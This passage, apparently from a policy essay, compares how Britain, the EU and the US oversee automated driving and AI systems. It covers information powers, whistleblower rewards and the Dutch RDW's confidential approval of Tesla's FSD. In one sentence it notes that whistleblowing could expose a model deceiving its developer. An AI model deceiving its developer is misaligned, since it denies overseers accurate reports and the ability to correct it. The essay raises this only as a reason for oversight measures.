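A more serious offence applies if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and death or serious injury results from an incident of that kind. Section 25 seems aimed at harm that occurs after a company withholds information, such as a second pedestrian being dragged in the same way. The Act also covers the liability of the nominated person and of senior managers. This could deter them more than a corporate fine, because a conviction would fall on them personally rather than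 on the shareholders.

The government can suspend an authorisation on suspicion alone while it investigates. The grounds are broad and include a single traffic offence by the vehicle. The suspension cannot outlast the investigation, except to allow time for further action. In urgent cases the government can skip the usual procedure, which requires it to explain its reasons. A public register must show suspensions and withdrawals as soon as possible.

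Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to reduce risk. Under section 61, their purpose is not to establish blame. Air accident investigators work similarly, and an engineer may speak more freely to an inspector who isn't trying to assign blame. The inspectors can demand information and forbid anyone to disturb or alter evidence, which could stop a manufacturer from updating a car before the inspectors have copied its software.

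Most of this is not yet in force. In May 2026 the official text still marked all of Part 1, which covers authorisation and information, as prospective. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

The government expects DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) to share much of the regulator's work. VCA is also Britain's type-approval authority and would receive manufacturers' reports under the UN rules. Some of the people judging a system in use could therefore be colleagues of those who approved it.

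### Powers in the European Union

EU vehicle law requires market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, to work separately from approval authorities, although both may belong to the same organisation. If a vehicle poses a serious risk or breaks the rules, the authority can restrict sales, require a recall or order the manufacturer to correct the vehicle. It must inform the other member states and the Commission, which can extend the measure to the whole EU.

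The AI Act is more explicit about data. For a high-risk system, an authority can demand the documentation, the data used to train and test the system, and the logs that the provider controls. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Like the Act's reporting duties, these powers do not apply directly to cars.

| Power | Britain's 2024 Act | EU vehicle law | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
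|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain records | Information notice, in a format the government chooses | Documents, software and algorithms | Documents, training and test data, logs; source code as a last resort |
| Stop a risk | Suspension on suspicion during an investigation | Restriction or recall | Restriction, withdrawal or recall if the provider does not correct the problem |
| Punish false information | Criminal offences | Penalties set by each country | Fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

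An authority's power to demand logs is useful only while the logs exist. The AI Act requires providers to keep them for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. If software misses a tumour and a doctor finds it a year later, the log of the original scan may be gone. Britain is considering a 39-month retention period for the data that insurers need to establish whether a car was driving itself. A similar period would suit medical software better than six months.

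### Whistleblowers

Even with all these powers, an authority has to know what to ask for. Any Cruise employee who knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian could have told NHTSA.

An EU directive of 2019 protects workers and contractors who report breaches of EU law in fields that include product and transport safety. They can go straight to an authority. If their employer then dismisses them, it has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

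American law also rewards informants in the vehicle industry, who can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government collects if their original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. A qualifying informant would have received between $150,000 and $450,000 from Cruise's $1.5 million settlement with NHTSA.

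California's SB 53 protects whistleblowing by certain employees of AI developers who work on critical safety risks, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. These measures could reveal cases in which a model deceives its developer. An authority should not punish a company on one person's word, because a whistleblower may be mistaken or bear a grudge, but it can use the tip to identify which recording to request.

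### One approval, many countries

Under the UN treaty behind Regulation 185, if a country finds that vehicles do not match an approval granted elsewhere, it can stop their sale and use on its territory until the manufacturer corrects them. The country must also inform the authority that granted the approval, and only that authority can withdraw it.

An authority that sees only its own country's figures may miss a problem that is clear in the combined figures. If the invented fleet were spread evenly over ten countries, each would have about two crashes before the June update and four after it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 69 per cent of the time, so none of the ten authorities would have much reason to act. Chance would produce a split as uneven as the whole fleet's less than 2 per cent of the time.

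Authorities under the treaty share approval documents through a UN database called DETA, so an official in Tokyo can look up a certificate from Germany. DETA was designed for approvals, so authorities would need to add in-service reports to it or pool them elsewhere. UN Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, sets a precedent for sharing more than certificates. It requires an authority, before granting its first approval, to tell the others through DETA how it assesses manufacturers.

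Britain's Act lets the government use its investigative powers to help a foreign authority with similar functions. The foreign authority has to request the information first, and it is unlikely to do that if it has not noticed a problem.

Countries that only recognise approvals may also lack the expertise to use the reports they receive, since under Britain's interpretation the competence requirements in Regulation 185 do not apply to them. That interpretation is reasonable for approval, because mutual recognition would save little work if every country had to be able to repeat the assessment, but it is less convincing once a system is on the road. A country without engineers who can read a safety case would have to trust the foreign authority or ban the cars on weak evidence. Small countries could avoid this by sharing a team of engineers.

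### The vote on Tesla's system

Tesla's driver-assistance system went through a different EU procedure, meant for technology that existing rules do not allow. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current rules require. The Dutch authority, RDW, granted an approval in April 2026 and said it was at first valid only in the Netherlands. Other countries may recognise it individually. The approval can cover the whole Union only if a committee supports it by a majority of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population.

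EU approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member countries. Italy's endorsement in November brought the total to 12, according to Prior's *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (2026). The committee may vote on 15 December, according to the *Q&A* (2026) published by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the Commission wants further safety changes before it authorises the system.

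The need for votes gives other countries some influence over a system that they did not assess. In July France's transport minister said the country would not approve it in its existing form, because of speeding and weak monitoring of the driver's attention. In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut in how far the system may exceed the speed limit, from 50 to 10 per cent according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, this lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. The change may well have been an attempt to win votes. It also raises the question of why RDW accepted the wider margin in April.

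### What RDW kept confidential

In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, RDW reported more than 3,000 hours of testing. It said it had checked that Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and that its own data experts had reviewed the statistical analysis. It also made Tesla report monthly instead of annually. Citing commercial confidentiality, RDW did not publish the test results or explain how it had checked that the data were complete.

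RDW's general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, told Reuters, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively" (*Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*).

RDW also changed its published conclusion. In April it called the system safer than other driver-assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe", without giving data for either statement. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, no incidents in 24 million kilometres is consistent with a true rate of up to one every eight million kilometres. But RDW's explanation does not define a relevant incident, so readers can't tell whether the figure excludes only minor damage or minor injuries as well.

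Reuters learned more by requesting the correspondence under public-records laws. Kirkham and Mannes reported that in April 2025 a Tesla employee wanted RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said the company could not provide more information until the matter was clear. RDW replied that manufacturers can always ask for an exemption from disclosure. It told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld anything at Tesla's request.

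*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarises what Reuters later found in hundreds of pages obtained from regulators in seven countries. Tesla objected to a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work and said it would withhold payment until it received a breakdown of the hours. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an RDW inspector present, and RDW offered to watch some tests remotely.

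The disputed bill came to about €9 for each Dutch car that now has the system. In one exchange, when Tesla resisted a meeting about software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question Tesla's process. These emails do not prove that the assessment was poor, since an authority can reasonably drop a redundant meeting. But they concern the kind of check that outsiders cannot repeat, and RDW's published account does not mention them.

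Critics want to see the evidence. Within days of the approval, ETSC put its questions to the authority in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It also asked the Commission for a more open process in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped to draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep RDW's test details secret. The Dutch minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause the approval. He told parliament that Tesla's disputed statistics had played no part in it, according to Dutch News' *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*.

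Other authorities received some of the Dutch data, although those in six countries told Reuters that they could not release it either. Norway's road administration found that Tesla's public statistics indicated greater safety than the data under review. So confidential sharing let a second authority check a company's claim. The public learned of the finding from emails the administration had sent to drivers.

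### Redacted crash reports in the United States

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two crashes from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 had stopped in a live motorway lane with driver assistance on. Other vehicles hit the cars from behind, and both Tesla drivers died.

The news site Electrek matched the two crashes to Tesla's published reports to NHTSA. Tesla had the account of the crash, the software version and the field on the system's operating area redacted from both reports as confidential business information. Readers could see that in each crash the system was on and the car was stationary, but not why it had stopped or whether both cars were running the same software. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further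 cases found in the redacted records.

NHTSA sees the full reports and can still find patterns in them, but the redactions prevent anyone else from noticing a pattern it has missed. Similarly, Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions about its robotaxi, the Cybercab, but the public version of the answers contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

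### Between secrecy and full publication

Manufacturers have some good reasons for secrecy. Source code, training data and the detailed design of a model are worth a lot to competitors, and a crash report may identify an injured person. The authority also has reason to keep its exact test scenarios secret, because publishing them would help manufacturers tune their software to them.

Companies may also share less with an authority that publishes what it receives. This argument against publishing is strong where reporting is voluntary, but weaker where a manufacturer needs approval, because the authority can refuse to approve a system if the manufacturer holds back evidence. When Tesla made further information conditional on secrecy, RDW could have replied that it would delay the application.

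Tesla's American statistics provide the best argument for publication. Researchers found the mismatched comparison in them only because the company had published its figures and described its method. If RDW's analysis contained a similar mistake, nobody outside the authorities could find it.

EU law bars public authorities from citing commercial confidentiality to refuse requests for information on emissions into the environment. No equivalent rule covers crashes, although people can learn no more about a company's engineering from its crash rate than from its exhaust figures.

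Authorities could publish a good deal without exposing a manufacturer's technology:

- They could publish their methods, including definitions, pass marks and the way they checked the data, while keeping the exact test scenarios secret.
- They could publish total crashes and distance for each manufacturer, by type of road.
- They could replace each software version with a code. Readers of the two Tesla reports could then see whether the cars had the same version without learning which it was.
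- They could release the account of a crash once the investigation is over, with personal details removed.

The totals need to be separate for each manufacturer. Perren and colleagues would have given each company's comparison with human driving only to that company, and published figures for the whole scheme. If three manufacturers drove equal distances and had 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 crashes per million kilometres, the public would see an average of 0.2 and not know that one system crashed four times as often as each of the others.

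An outside researcher could check raw data that an authority can't publish. Dudley Curtis of ETSC suggested to Reuters that Tesla give its data to a university for independent verification. The researcher would need funding from outside Tesla and the right to publish unwelcome results.

EU medical device law requires manufacturers of implants and the highest-risk devices to write a public summary of safety and clinical performance, which a notified body validates. A similar document for the approval of Tesla's system could give the number of test runs of each kind and how many the car failed, the crashes and kilometres in each monthly report, and RDW's definition of a relevant incident.
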